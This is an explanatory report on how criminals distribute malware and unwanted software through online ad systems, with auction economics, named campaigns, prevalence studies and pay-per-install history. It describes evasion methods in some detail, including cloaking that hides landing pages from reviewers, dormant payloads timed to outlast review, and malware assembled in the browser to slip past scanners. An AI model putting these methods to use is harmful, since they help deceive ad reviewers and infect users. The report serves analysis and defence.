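# Platform liability and incentives when ad systems distribute deceptive or harmful software

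## How online advertising works and where harmful software enters

Online advertising is the sale of space on web pages and in apps to anyone who wants to show a message to their users. It pays for much of the free web, including search engines, social networks, news sites and games. Most buyers are ordinary businesses, but some are criminals who use ads to spread malicious programs or defraud people who respond, and the companies selling the ads take money from both. Platform liability is the question of when, if ever, the law should hold those companies responsible for harm their advertisers cause. Incentives matter because a company that refuses a harmful ad loses the fee. Companies that sell access to AI models face a related problem when customers use the models to harm others, and later sections examine how far the lessons of advertising apply to them.

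In this report, an *ad platform* is a company that sells ad space and decides which ads run, such as Google or Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. An *ad exchange* is a market that auctions space on other companies' websites, often through several resellers. An *intermediary* is any party between the advertiser and the person who sees the ad, including platforms, exchanges, ad networks, agencies and resellers.

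### Buying space from a platform

To advertise a free PDF reader to people searching for one, its maker opens an account with Google, writes the ad, picks the search words that should trigger it, sets the most it will pay for a click, and names a landing page, the web page that opens when someone clicks. When someone searches, according to Google's explanation for advertisers, the system gathers every ad whose search words match and removes the ineligible ones, such as ads aimed at another country and ads that Google has disapproved for breaking its policies. It ranks the rest by a score called Ad Rank, which combines the bid with the quality of the ad and landing page, the circumstances of the search, and a few other factors.

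An ad that passes review competes on the same terms as any other. Google lists six factors for the auction, and the likelihood that the advertiser is a fraud is not one of them. The closest is the quality of the ad and landing page, which includes their usefulness and relevance. Expected clicks also raise an ad's score, according to Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, and a false promise can attract many clicks.

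The price comes from a version of the *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only what it takes to beat the runner-up. If the genuine maker of the PDF reader bids $2.00 a click, an impostor offering an infected copy bids $3.00, and their ads are of equal quality, the impostor wins and pays $2.01 for each click. Without a rival, it would pay the reserve price, a minimum that the seller sets, say 50 cents.

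When one space is for sale, a bidder under this rule does best to bid exactly what a click is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price, which the rival's bid sets. Bidding less would save nothing and lose some auctions worth winning, while bidding more would only add wins in which the click costs more than it is worth. Facebook's *Bidding Overview* also recommends that advertisers bid their true value. A click's value to the impostor includes whatever it can steal from the person who clicks, so it may well outbid an honest company that gives its program away.

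Even when the impostor loses the auction, it raises the platform's income. If the impostor bids only $1.50, the genuine maker wins and pays $1.51. Without the impostor, the genuine maker would pay 50 cents for the same click. The effect is smaller when several honest bidders are close behind, because removing the impostor then barely changes the price.

Google's auctions are more complicated than a pure second-price auction. Google compares Ad Ranks, so a better ad can win with a lower bid, and it sells several positions at once. In Google's example, five advertisers have Ad Ranks of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, and an ad needs 40 to appear above the search results and 8 to appear below them. The advertiser at 80 pays just enough to beat 50. The advertiser at 50 has no eligible rival behind it, so it pays just enough to clear 40. Below the results, the advertiser at 30 pays enough to beat 10, the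 advertiser at 10 pays enough to clear 8, and the advertiser at 5 does not appear. Google adds that a wide lead over the next ad can raise the winner's price, which would not happen in a pure second-price auction. It also prices some ads on other websites differently.

A Facebook advertiser can bid $10 for each installation of its app but pay for each impression, that is, each time the ad appears on someone's screen. To compare this bid with others, Facebook estimates how likely a given person is to install the app. If the chance is one in 500, a $10 bid is worth about two cents for one showing to that person. The actual cost per installation is usually around or below the bid. Advertisers can also choose to pay per action, such as a click on a link, according to Facebook's *Cost Per Action Ads*. When the advertiser's goal is installations, Facebook shows the ad to the people it estimates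 are most likely to install the app, who are also the likeliest victims if the app is harmful.

Under all these arrangements, the platform earns its money before the user reaches the landing page. Alphabet, Google's parent company, states in its annual report for 2025 that it records revenue from performance ads, which aim at an immediate response, when a user engages with the ad. It records revenue from brand ads when the ad appears or a user views it. What happens on the landing page does not change the recorded revenue.

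### Buying space through an exchange

A publisher, such as a news or games site, often leaves the sale of its ad space to others. It places a short piece of code, called an ad tag, on its pages. When a visitor opens a page, the tag makes the browser request an ad from an ad network or exchange, which chooses one while the page loads. Google is a large operator here too. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a US judge let Google keep both its exchange and the software publishers use to manage their ad space, subject to six years of conduct rules.

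The buyer of the space may not be an advertiser. *Knowing Your Enemy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) describes *ad syndication*, in which an ad network resells space to other networks. The code that the first network sends to the browser fetches a tag from a second network, which supplies an ad or passes the space on again. The last network sends the ad straight to the browser, so the reputable company that first sold the space may never receive a copy to inspect.

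Several parties take a share of what the advertiser spends:

| Party | What it does | What it earns | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, if there is one | Buys space for the advertiser | A fee, or a commission on the advertiser's spending | As the campaign runs |
| Ad exchange | Auctions the space | A share of the price | When a visitor sees or clicks the ad |
| Ad network or reseller | Buys space and sells it on | The margin between the two prices | When a visitor sees or clicks the ad |
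| Publisher | Provides the space | An amount per impression or per click | When a visitor sees or clicks the ad |

When Google sells an ad on a partner's site, its parent company, Alphabet, generally records the full amount it bills the advertiser as revenue and the partner's payment as a cost. In a hypothetical sale where the advertiser pays a dollar and the site receives 70 cents, Alphabet would record a dollar of revenue and 70 cents of cost. A company that merely arranged the sale would record 30 cents of revenue. Alphabet says it reports sales this way because it controls the ad space before the customer gets it, is primarily responsible to the customer and has some discretion over the price. This accounting treatment concerns control of the ad space and does not settle whether Google controls what appears in it.

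A campaign that Li and colleagues traced in 2011 went through this kind of resale. The home page of a popular games site carried an ad tag that queried Google and DoubleClick, Google's exchange, which referred the browser to a third-party ad network. Attackers had set up this network to trade with DoubleClick, and its name differed by one letter from that of a legitimate ad company. It delivered an ordinary-looking image and a hidden frame. Without any click on the ad, the frame sent the browser to a redirecting site and then to a fake virus scanner, which prompted the visitor to download a malicious program. Every malicious party in the chain used cloaking, showing reviewers a harmless page and chosen visitors a harmful one. The attackers rotated more than 24 ad networks, 16 redirecting sites and 84 fake scanners through the campaign.

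Distributors of harmful software can enter the ad system by buying a place in the resale chain, opening an advertiser's account with a platform, placing ads through an agency, or breaking into a network, exchange or ad server that already carries honest ads. In *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue*, Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues (2014) found that exchanges often served malicious ads supplied by other exchanges, and that the vast majority of publishers trusted their ad suppliers and added no filter of their own.

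### Four kinds of harm

*Malware* is software built to act against the person whose device it runs on. The fake scanner of 2011 is an example. Microsoft's security software classed the scanner's page as a trojan downloader, a program that poses as something useful and then downloads more malicious code.

*Unwanted software* means programs, such as adware, that are installed by deception or without real consent. Security companies do not always class these programs as malware. For example, a free video player might also install a browser toolbar that fills every page with extra ads. The toolbar may steal nothing, and its maker may say the user agreed to it by clicking through a consent box.

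*Malvertising* is the use of paid ads to deliver malware or lead people to it. Li and colleagues cite a case in which a fake virus scanner reached visitors to the *New York Times* home page. Zarras and colleagues distinguish two methods. In a *drive-by download*, the ad exploits a flaw in the browser or one of its add-ons to install malware silently. In a *deceptive download*, the ad persuades people to install the malware themselves, for instance by telling them that a video needs an updated player.

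A *scam ad* is an ad meant to defraud the person who sees it, whether or not it involves software. For example, an ad for a nonexistent investment fund is a scam ad even if a fake adviser collects deposits by bank transfer and the victim installs nothing.

### Who bears the loss

When the infected PDF reader empties someone's bank account, the platform still keeps the $2.01 it charged for each click. The thief is usually abroad or hiding behind a false identity, and even the number of offenders can be hard to determine. In the 2011 campaign, the registration records of the malicious ad networks looked quite different from those of the redirecting sites and the scanners, so Li and colleagues suspected several operators. All the domains were new and due to expire within a year.

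An externality is a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction. In online advertising, the transaction is between the advertiser and the seller of ad space, so the losses of people who click on a harmful ad are an externality. Alphabet's costs of revenue include payments to partner sites and content providers, equipment, and staff such as content reviewers, but not these losses. The losses can affect its accounts if they lead to legal action. According to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, the company records a charge for a legal matter once an unfavorable outcome is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount.

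Alphabet counts revenue only where it will probably collect the money, so an advertiser who pays with a stolen card threatens Google's income in a way that one who steals from viewers but pays its bills on time does not. Platforms have other reasons to keep out advertisers who steal from viewers, since users may stop clicking on ads and honest advertisers may leave. But these pressures are weaker when victims never connect their loss with the ad.

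Courts and legislators can move some of the loss back onto the intermediary. *Liability* is legal responsibility for a wrong, which usually means paying compensation or a penalty. *Secondary liability* is legal responsibility for helping, or profiting from, a wrong that someone else commits. *Immunity* is protection from a legal claim that might otherwise succeed. The best-known example online is Section 230, a 1996 US law that stops courts from treating online services as the publisher of content that others provide. Secondary liability matters here because the direct offender is often out of reach, leaving the intermediary as the only party a victim or regulator can find.

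### Why evidence on scam ads counts

Researchers have studied how malicious programs spread through ad networks. But much of the best evidence on what platforms earn from harmful ads and give up by removing them is about scam ads in general. The following sections use this evidence where there is none specific to software, and label it as evidence about scams.

Deceptive ads and ads that spread harmful software use the same channel. Li and colleagues point out that drive-by downloads, scams and phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or bank details) typically depend on a malicious advertiser or ad network. Click fraud, in which cheats generate false clicks to earn money from advertisers, more often involves a malicious or compromised publisher. The seller of a fake investment and the distributor of an infected program therefore open the same sort of account, bid in the same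 auctions, face the same review and pay the same fees. The categories also overlap. Li and colleagues classify fake virus scanners as scams, although the one they traced was also spreading malware.

Scam ads on Facebook are best compared with ads for deceptive downloads on a platform that sells its own space. An ad for a fake PDF reader, like an ad for a fake investment, works only if somebody believes it and clicks. Scam ads are a poorer guide to drive-by downloads hidden behind several resellers, where the exchange may never have held the ad itself, the victim need not click on anything, and a browser maker can stop the attack by fixing the flaw it exploits.

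## How harmful software gets through ad systems, and how often

An advertiser who wants to spread malware has to get past the company that sells the ad space and then the person who sees the ad. The advertiser usually runs a harmless-looking ad from an advertiser account, uses a filter to hide the harmful content from reviewers, and sends other viewers through a chain of redirects to a landing page that leads to an installation. Security companies have traced enough campaigns to show how each stage works, but it is much less clear how often the whole process succeeds. Published rates of bad ads range from under 1% to more than 50%, and most of them combine harmful software with other kinds of fraud.

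### From an account to an installation

Attackers can open new advertiser accounts under real or borrowed names, rent accounts from agencies in good standing with the platform, or steal them. The security company Bitdefender found at least 35 hijacked Google advertiser accounts running more than 200 malicious ads, according to Bîzgă's *Hijacked Google Ads Push Fake 7-Zip, Notepad++ and Office Downloads* (2026). The accounts came from at least 15 countries, and many had previously advertised charities, law firms, hotels or travel agencies, so Bitdefender concluded that they had been stolen. A stolen account keeps its owner's record with the platform, and if Google checked who the advertiser was, it would find a real business.

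An ad can lead people to harmful software without containing anything harmful. On a search page, the ad is a few lines of text naming a popular program, and it may be false only about who is offering the download.

Cloaking hides the harmful page behind an ad from the platform's reviewers. The attacker's server checks details such as each visitor's location, browser and route to the page before it responds, so the platform can approve a page that no victim will ever see. Larger operations sort visitors with a *traffic distribution system*, software that chooses a destination for each one. *Deniability by Design* (2025), from the network security company Infoblox, notes that the advertising industry developed these systems to match people with offers. Finding one in an ad's redirect chain therefore does not prove wrongdoing.

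The browser may pass through several addresses between the ad and the landing page. Each can run its own check on the visitor, and the attacker can replace any of them without changing the approved ad. In Li and colleagues' 2011 data, malicious chains averaged about eight addresses, compared with fewer than four for ad chains in general. Malicious domains stayed in use for about three days on average, although a campaign could last for months.

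The landing page usually imitates an official download site. Attackers often keep the harmful file, or the instructions for getting it, on a reputable file-sharing or note-taking service, because filters that judge web addresses by reputation let such services through. They also use publicly shared chatbot pages for this purpose, as a later section describes.

Attackers have also found ways to hide the last step, installation. In a campaign called SourTrade, which has targeted retail investors and cryptocurrency users since late 2024, the victim's browser receives the malware in pieces and assembles it. Security tools that inspect network traffic therefore never encounter a complete malicious file, according to ThaiCERT's *SourTrade Campaign Uses Malvertising to Trick Browsers into Assembling Malicious Files* (2026), which summarizes research by the ad security company Confiant.

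### The fake virus scanner of 2011

Several parties each did part of the cloaking for the fake scanner that reached visitors to a games site through DoubleClick in 2011. Li and colleagues found the campaign on 65 publisher pages between June 21 and August 19 of that year, and they revisited those pages with different settings to see how each party behaved. The malicious ad network forwarded each internet address only once, and only if the visitor used Internet Explorer and had arrived from another web page. The redirecting site sent nothing harmful to some groups of addresses, including those of Amazon's data centers, where researchers often run automated browsers. The fake scanner attacked only people using Internet Explorer 6, a browser then about ten years old. As a result, someone who checked the ad a second time from the same office, or who used a newer browser, saw only a banner.

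Google Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous web addresses, caught 11 of the 84 fake scanners, 4 of the 16 redirecting sites and none of the 24 malicious ad networks. The scanners were the easiest part of the campaign to replace. The ad networks mattered far more because their trading relationships brought in visitors, but they served only an image and a hidden frame, so a malware detector had little to find. To stop the campaign at the ad networks, an exchange would have had to check who its trading partners were as well as what their ads contained.

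Because ad networks resell ad space, a network can help deliver a malicious ad without dealing directly with the malicious party. Li and colleagues examined 938 malicious ad delivery chains that Safe Browsing and Microsoft's Forefront scanner had flagged, and 64% of them passed through more than one ad network. DoubleClick appeared in 101 of the chains but connected directly to a malicious party in only eight. In the others, there was at least one more network in between. The researchers counted 86 well-known, legitimate ad networks that had referred browsers to malicious ones.

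### From silent exploits to persuasion

Much of the malvertising of that period needed no cooperation from the victim. Safe Browsing and Forefront flagged 286 infected home pages in the 2011 crawl, of which 168 carried drive-by downloads and 66 carried scams such as fake virus scanners. More than half of the drive-by cases that Forefront recognized came from Blackhole, a ready-made kit for attacking known flaws in browsers and programs such as Java and Adobe's PDF software. In one such attack, malicious ads that ran on Yahoo's site from December 31, 2013 to January 4, 2014 probably infected about 27,000 computers an hour, according to an estimate that Zarras and colleagues cite. The estimate assumes that 9% of the visitors who received the ads were vulnerable, a rate the researchers describe as typical.

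Drive-by downloads are now harder because browsers update automatically and no longer support the Flash and Java plug-ins that exploit kits like Blackhole attacked. An attacker who persuades people to install harmful software themselves can reach even a fully updated computer.

Recent campaigns rely heavily on persuasion. Microsoft's *Threat actors misuse Node.js to deliver malware and other malicious payloads* (2025) describes malicious ads that lead people to imitation websites, where they download an installer disguised as real software. Cohen (2026), writing for Pillar Research in March, described Google ads that led to copies of the installation instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The copies matched the originals except for one altered command, which downloaded an *infostealer*, a program that sends data such as saved passwords and login cookies to the attacker.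 In both campaigns, the victims believed they were installing what they had searched for.

Confiant's *MAQ Index* (2026) reports that forced redirects, in which an ad sends the browser to another site without a click, kept growing in legitimate ad channels. Browsers have long offered publishers a setting that blocks these redirects, but none of the sites that Zarras and colleagues crawled for their 2014 study used it.

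### TamperedChef, the fake Node.js and the stolen accounts

TamperedChef is an infostealer hidden in a free program called AppSuite PDF Editor. Shetty, in *TamperedChef serves bad ads, with infostealers as the main course*, gives a timeline compiled by researchers at the security company Sophos. The operators launched the campaign on June 26, 2025, using Google Ads and manipulated search results. The stealing functions stayed dormant for 56 days, during which the program appeared to be an ordinary PDF editor. On August 21 the operators sent a command that made it start stealing passwords, cookies and browsing history. Sophos began its response on September 3 and found more than 300 affected computers at over 100 of its customers. Across the campaign it identified victims in 19 countries.

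Paid ad campaigns typically run for 30 to 60 days, and Shetty infers that the operators waited for theirs to end before activating the software's harmful functions, to infect as many computers as possible. Because of the delay, a platform employee who opened the landing page in July, installed the editor and used it for an afternoon would probably have found nothing to object to, even without cloaking. The installers carried digital signatures from companies registered in Malaysia and the United States, which made Windows less likely to warn the user.

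According to the security company Truesec, whose findings Shetty cites, the same operators had been using ads since August 2024 to promote OneStart and Epibrowser. Security companies class both programs as potentially unwanted software, a milder category than infostealers. Truesec regarded these ads as tests of the distribution network that later delivered the infostealer.

A fake installer for Node.js, a free program that developers use to run JavaScript code, got through an ad system under a verified name. Elastic Security Labs traced the campaign in *Lost in relocation* (2026) after one of the company's customers searched for Node.js and clicked a sponsored result. The landing page imitated a Node.js site, and its download link redirected to a file on Storj, a legitimate storage service. The file displayed a fake installation window while it downloaded a second program, which Elastic named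 OXLOADER, and requested administrator rights to run it. OXLOADER installed an infostealer, but shut down if the computer looked like a security lab's test machine or if its settings placed it in Russia or certain other former Soviet republics. Few antivirus products recognized OXLOADER.

Google had verified the advertiser as a person based in Ukraine. Elastic could not tell whether that person ran the campaign, fronted for someone else or had sold the identity. The ad last ran on April 23, 2026, and it is unclear who stopped it. The redirecting address was still delivering malware on May 13. The advertiser and all its campaigns disappeared from Google on May 14, three weeks after the ad last ran.

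The hijacked accounts that Bitdefender found were used to advertise free and commercial Mac software, including 7-Zip, LibreOffice and Microsoft Office, to people searching for those names. The ads led to pages on Evernote, a note-taking service, laid out like installation guides, with instructions to open Terminal, the Mac's command window, and paste in a line of encoded text. This installed an infostealer called MacSync. All the pages belonged to a single Evernote account, so one person or group was probably behind them. The malware used an access key found in an earlier campaign that spread fake installers through Meta's ads. Bîzgă concludes that the same people, or a closely linked group, were probably buying ads on both platforms. If so, a ban by Google would not have stopped them from advertising on Meta.

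These accounts come from companies that sell malware protection, and any victim counts in them cover only those companies' own customers. None includes the number of people who saw or clicked on the ads, so the accounts cannot show what share of the platforms' business these campaigns make up.

### Ad companies under suspicion

Nothing in these three cases suggests that Google knew what its customers were doing. Infoblox, however, accuses some smaller ad companies of serving criminals as a regular part of their business.

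Infoblox's *Vexing and Vicious* (2025) explains how a group it calls VexTrio does business. Hackers break into ordinary websites and insert a link supplied by an ad company such as Los Pollos, a Swiss-Czech firm that Infoblox counts as part of VexTrio. The link sends visitors into the company's traffic distribution system, which chooses a scam, a fake app or a malware download for each visitor. The ad company pays the hacker as it would pay a publisher, usually when a visitor does something such as entering an email address or card number. According to the hosting company GoDaddy, nearly 40% of the hacked sites that redirected visitors in 2024 sent them to VexTrio through Los Pollos links.

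On November 13, 2024, researchers at Qurium publicly linked Los Pollos to VexTrio, and four days later Los Pollos announced that it would stop one of its services. Within days, several apparently unrelated groups of hackers switched to the same replacement system. The timing gave Infoblox better evidence than usual. It analyzed 4.5 million responses to the address lookups that one type of hacked site used to find its next destination. Infoblox concluded that the replacement system's operators had worked closely with VexTrio for years, but it could not identify them.

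Infoblox argues that companies like Los Pollos cannot claim ignorance as Google can. They choose their advertisers from a closed pool, vet the people who send them visitors, and keep records of the payments. Those records could identify the hackers, so Infoblox proposes testing whether an ad company is merely being abused by asking it to hand over the records, which such a company should be willing to do.

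The case against PropellerAds, an ad network based in Cyprus, is more contested. Infoblox uses the name Vane Viper for the network's parent company, AdTech Holding, and about 60,000 associated web domains. It found traffic to these domains in about half of its customers' networks. Infoblox concluded that PropellerAds had ignored criminal abuse of its service. It also concluded, with moderate to high confidence, that several ad-fraud campaigns had started from infrastructure it attributes to the company, but said it had not verified whether anyone at PropellerAds directed them. PropellerAds called the report defamatory and said it runs an automated platform connecting independent advertisers and publishers (The Hacker News, 2025).

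The disagreement is about what can be proved from a shared network. A traffic distribution system leaves much the same technical traces whether its owner is complicit or careless, so evidence about servers and domain names can show that harmful traffic passed through a company, but not what its managers knew. The company holds the internal records that would settle the question.

### Counting bad ads

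The best-documented rates are old. For the 2011 study, Li and colleagues ran an automated browser that opened the home pages of 90,000 popular websites every three days and reloaded each page three times to draw different ads. About 53,100 of the pages led to ads. The researchers then built a detector, MadTracer, that examines the chain of domains that delivered an ad rather than the ad's content. It uses features such as how long each domain is registered for, how often the domain appears and whether it has any known role in advertising. MadTracer flagged 9,568 chains as malicious on 617 home pages, or just over 1% of the pages with ads. About 5% of the flagged chains were false alarms.

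MadTracer found 15 times as many malicious chains as Safe Browsing and Forefront combined, but that ratio overstates its advantage in finding harmful software. About 80% of its chains involved click fraud, which installs nothing on the visitor's computer and which the other two tools mostly missed because they look for malicious programs. In the October 2011 data, MadTracer flagged 627 chains leading to drive-by downloads, and the other tools flagged 216. Excluding its false alarms, MadTracer found about two and a half times as many as they did. Over the whole study, drive-by downloads and fake virus scanners accounted for about 1,860 of the 9,568 chains.

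The browser in this study never clicked on an ad. The study could therefore detect attacks that started without a click, but it would have missed TamperedChef, the fake Node.js installer and the hijacked accounts, which all began with someone clicking an ad.

Zarras and colleagues collected 673,596 different ads over three months from the most and least popular sites in a ranking of a million, a random selection of the rest, and pages that had previously been malicious. They tested each ad with 49 lists of dangerous domains, an emulated browser that detects attacks, and VirusTotal, which submits files to dozens of antivirus products. About 1% of the ads (6,601) showed signs of being malicious. In nearly three quarters of these cases, the sign was a domain that appeared on more than five of the lists, which cover spam and phishing as well as malware. Only 68 cases involved a malicious program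 file.

The share of malicious ads varied widely between networks, and at some it was more than a third of the ads the researchers saw. Most of these networks were small, but one that supplied nearly 3% of all ads also supplied a significant share of the malicious ones. Some malicious ads had gone through as many as 30 resale auctions, while harmless ads went through at most 15. The last auctions in the longest chains typically involved only networks that the study had caught serving malicious ads. The top 10,000 websites carried 82% of the malicious ads and 77% of all ads, so attackers seem to have gone where the audience was.

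The highest rate comes from a narrower channel, ads that arrive as browser notifications after a person has allowed a website to send them. *Measuring Abuse in Web Push Advertising* (Subramani, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that granted this permission to thousands of sites in September and October 2019, clicked on the notifications and grouped similar messages into campaigns. The system identified 5,143 ads, and the researchers judged 51% of them malicious. Most of the examples they describe are scams, such as fake prizes, surveys that collect personal details and false PayPal alerts, so the figure is mainly evidence about fraud. The sample also came largely from 15 ad networks, including PropellerAds, that were chosen because they sold notification ads.

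Phone apps have received less attention. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MadDroid*, ran 40,000 Android apps automatically and found that 2,322 (about 6%) delivered what they call devious ads. These include ads that download malicious apps, but also gambling and pornographic images and pictures with a false "close" button.

The most recent large counts come from Confiant's *MAQ Index H1 2025* (2025) and its 2026 successor. For the first half of 2025, Confiant analyzed 550 billion impressions on tens of thousands of what it calls premium sites and apps. According to PropellerAds' *How to Protect Ad Campaigns from Malware Traffic in 2026*, Confiant found about one risky ad in every 78, counting scams and AI-generated deception as well as malware. PropellerAds is an unexpected source for this figure, since Confiant was one of the companies that worked with Infoblox on the report accusing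 PropellerAds. In the 2026 edition, Confiant put the rate at one impression in 133 for ads that were "dangerous or highly disruptive". The apparent fall may reflect a different description of bad ads, and neither figure counts harmful software separately.

### Why the rates do not add up to one

These studies count different things:

| Source | Unit counted | What qualifies as bad | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
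| Li and colleagues, 2011 data | Home pages with ads | Drive-by downloads, scams, click fraud | Just over 1% |
| Zarras and colleagues, 2014 | Different ads | Malware, suspicious redirects, blocklisted domains | About 1% |
| Subramani and colleagues, 2019 data | Notification ads | Mostly scams | 51% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | Android apps | Malware, banned images, deceptive buttons | About 6% |
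| Confiant, first half of 2025 | Impressions on premium sites | Scams, malware, AI-generated deception | 1 in 78 |
| Confiant, 2026 edition | Impressions | Dangerous or highly disruptive ads | 1 in 133 |

The measured rate of malicious ads can depend on whether one counts ads or impressions. Suppose a network shows 100 different ads, and the one malicious ad reaches a million people while each of the others reaches a thousand. The malicious ad makes up 1% of the ads but about 91% of the impressions. If the attacker instead showed it to only a few chosen victims, its share of impressions would be lower than its share of ads. *You Get What You Sample* (2026), a paper on measuring web security, distinguishes a problem's prevalence among websites from its impact, which depends on factors such as how many people it reaches. The rates for home pages and apps are closer to prevalence, and Confiant's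 are closer to impact.

In a press release carried as Scoop's *Infoblox Unveils 2025 DNS Threat Landscape Report*, Infoblox states that 82% of its customers' networks had looked up domains associated with malicious ad companies. One click by one employee in a year is enough to put an organization of 10,000 people in that 82%, whether or not anything was installed. Like some other widely quoted figures, the 82% therefore doesn't measure how harmful software gets through ad systems or how often it does.

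Detection is difficult because the tools used to identify bad ads give different results. *Dismantling Common Internet Services for Ad-Malware Detection* (Nettersheim, Arlt and Rademacher, 2024) tested 1.2 million domains, collected by crawling websites, against three services that block dangerous sites when a browser looks up an address. Quad9 blocked 3,395 domains, Cloudflare 2,229 and Cisco 472, but only seven domains were blocked by all three. Between about 1.5% and 3.2% of the domains each service blocked had any connection with advertising.

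On VirusTotal, by contrast, at least one contributing security company considered 8.8% of the domains suspicious or malicious, but the contributors agreed unanimously on the danger of only 141. Nettersheim and colleagues suggest that the blocking services' numbers are low partly because a single ad server may deliver both harmless and malicious ads. Blocking its domain would remove them all, so a service that fears blocking too much will not block it. The blocking criteria are also largely hidden from users. The researchers call for a common definition of malicious advertising, which does not yet exist.

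The measured rate of harmful ads also depends on when a study checks them. When Subramani and colleagues first checked the landing pages behind the notifications they collected, VirusTotal and Safe Browsing together flagged fewer than 1%. A month later, VirusTotal flagged 11% of the same pages, while Safe Browsing still flagged about 1%. Even a month's wait would have been too short for software like TamperedChef.

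Cloaking lowers the measured rates because the attacker's server tries to recognize automated visitors and show them something harmless. Targeting may also lower them, because a newly installed browser with no history may not receive the ads a platform would choose for a real person. False alarms raise the rates, as does seeding a sample with sites or networks already under suspicion. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

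Platforms are in the best position to measure how often ads lead to harmful software, since they know which ads they showed, to whom, and which advertisers they later banned. Google publishes the number of ads it removes (see the section on screening), but that number does not include the harmful ads it missed. Outsiders must rely on figures from companies that have something to sell. The Media Trust, an ad-scanning company, announced in 2026 that malvertising had overtaken email and direct hacking as the leading way of delivering malware worldwide, and CSO Online's *Targeted advertising is also targeting malware* (2026) remarked that the company may have an interest in playing up the threat. As of December 2026, no public study appears to measure what share of current ads leads to harmful software.

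## When installing unwanted software was a paid trade

Before they turned to stealing passwords, the people behind TamperedChef promoted OneStart and Epibrowser, which continued a type of business that once operated openly. In the 2000s and 2010s, companies with investors and published price lists paid one another for each installation of an unwanted program. Regulators, browser makers and security companies acted against this trade, and some of its financial records are public, so the remedies can be compared. The evidence here covers unwanted software, not scam ads in general.

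### Who paid for adware

Adware earns money by showing ads on the computer where it runs. Direct Revenue, a New York company, bundled its adware with free screensavers and games. The adware tracked the sites a person visited and opened related pop-up ads. Direct Revenue paid independent distributors several cents per installation, according to eWeek's *Spyware Lawsuit Alleges Computer Hijacking*. Many of these distributors were small companies that had left the spam business or made file-sharing programs, and some used their own sub-affiliates.

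Well-known companies bought the ads. MediaPost's *Priceline, Travelocity, Cingular Fined For Adware* reports the New York attorney general's findings on three of them. Over roughly 18 months in 2004 and 2005, the travel site Priceline paid Direct Revenue at least $481,765, its competitor Travelocity at least $767,955, and the phone company Cingular at least $592,172. Priceline received at least $3.6 million in bookings from these ads. None of the three admitted that the findings were accurate.

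Other merchants financed adware without dealing with its makers. Many merchants pay a commission to any website that sends them a customer, and an affiliate network tracks who earned it. *Affiliate Hall of Shame* (2006) documents pop-ups from the adware maker Direct Revenue that promoted two such websites, CoolSavings and MyPoints, to people already visiting a merchant's site. If someone registered and clicked back to the merchant, the merchant owed a commission for a customer it already had. The affiliate network's rules prohibited such traffic.

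Adware also showed search ads. *eBay Partner Network (teaching materials) with Ian Larkin*, from the website of the adware researcher Benjamin Edelman, describes a program, WhenU, that covered an advertiser's site with pay-per-click ads supplied by Google and its partners. The advertiser then paid for clicks from people who had already requested its site.

### How pay-per-install worked

Around 2010, a more organized version of the trade began, in which networks sold installations of many companies' software at once. Two studies presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2016 measured it. The first, *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* by Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues, explains how a sale worked. The *advertiser* was a software maker that wanted its program on more computers. The *publisher* distributed something people wanted, such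 as a free video player, and the network connected the two.

The network wrapped the publisher's program in its own downloader, which the publisher offered to the public. When someone ran the downloader, it sent details about the computer to the network's server, which replied with 5 to 50 offers of other software. The downloader dropped any offer whose conditions the computer did not meet and displayed up to ten of the rest, sometimes behind a single "Express Install" choice. It then reported each successful installation, and the network charged the advertiser and paid the publisher a share.

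About 20% of the offers required the downloader to skip computers running particular security products. Some advertisers also kept their programs dormant for up to 20 days so that the injected ads would not appear right after installation. TamperedChef later used a longer delay.

Publishers without a popular program could obtain "promotional tools" from resellers. These included ad banners imitating downloads of Java or Firefox, and a yellow bar with a message that the visitor's Flash player was out of date. An advertiser might not know which of these methods had produced its installations.

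Price lists for publishers showed rates of about $1.50 per installation in the United States, 80 cents in the United Kingdom and 2 to 10 cents in most of the world. The advertiser had to recover the cost from the computer's owner by injecting ads, redirecting searches or selling a subscription. "Cleanup" programs, which warned of alarming but vague faults until the owner paid, typically charged $30 to $40. Uniblue, which sold such software, paid its affiliates a 70% commission. That is $21 on a $30 subscription, so an affiliate buying American installations at $1.50 each would break even if one in 14 led to a sale.

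Installations without any pretense of consent were much cheaper. Underground services that put malware on hacked computers charged $7 to $180 per thousand installations, or at most 18 cents each, according to Krebs on Security (2011). Buyers of commercial installations presumably paid more because the consent screen let them present their business as legal.

In *An Analysis of Pay-per-install Economics Using Entity Graphs*, Kotzias and Caballero (2017) used the company filings that Spanish law requires to reconstruct three operations, which they did not name. The three took in €202.5 million between 2008 and 2015 and earned €23 million in profit, a margin of only about 11%. The operation with the highest revenue got 90% of it from pay-per-install. One to six people managed each operation through 15 to 32 companies, most of them shells set up to obtain code-signing certificates. When a security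 company distrusted one certificate, the operation could sign its software with another.

### Two measurements from 2016

Thomas and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, wrote programs that imitated the downloaders of four large networks: Amonetize, InstallMonetizer, OpenCandy and Outbrowse. The programs requested offers from each network every hour from January 8, 2015 to January 7, 2016, and collected 446,852 offers for 1,211 products. The researchers ran the software in an isolated test environment, grouped it into 873 families and checked each against VirusTotal. In an average week, 59% of the families on offer were flagged by at least one antivirus product. The share ranged from 20% at OpenCandy to 85% at InstallMonetizer, so some networks were much more selective about their customers than others.

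The researchers used Google Safe Browsing to estimate the effect on users. In the second half of 2015, it displayed more than 60 million warnings a week about pay-per-install software, nearly three times as many as for malware. This is a count of warnings rather than infected computers, and one person could see several. Google's cleanup tool for its Chrome browser, which users chose to run, found tens of millions of installations in a year. The makers of 14 of the 15 most common families it detected were paying for installations at the time, although some copies may have been installed in other ways.

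The second study, *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services* by Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero, looked at computers instead of networks. It used records of software downloads from January 2013 to July 2014 on 3.9 million Windows machines whose owners had agreed to share data with the security company Symantec. It found software from at least one publisher of potentially unwanted programs on 54% of the machines. Software from the largest such publisher, the Israeli company Perion, was on about a million machines, more than had software from the graphics-chip maker NVIDIA.

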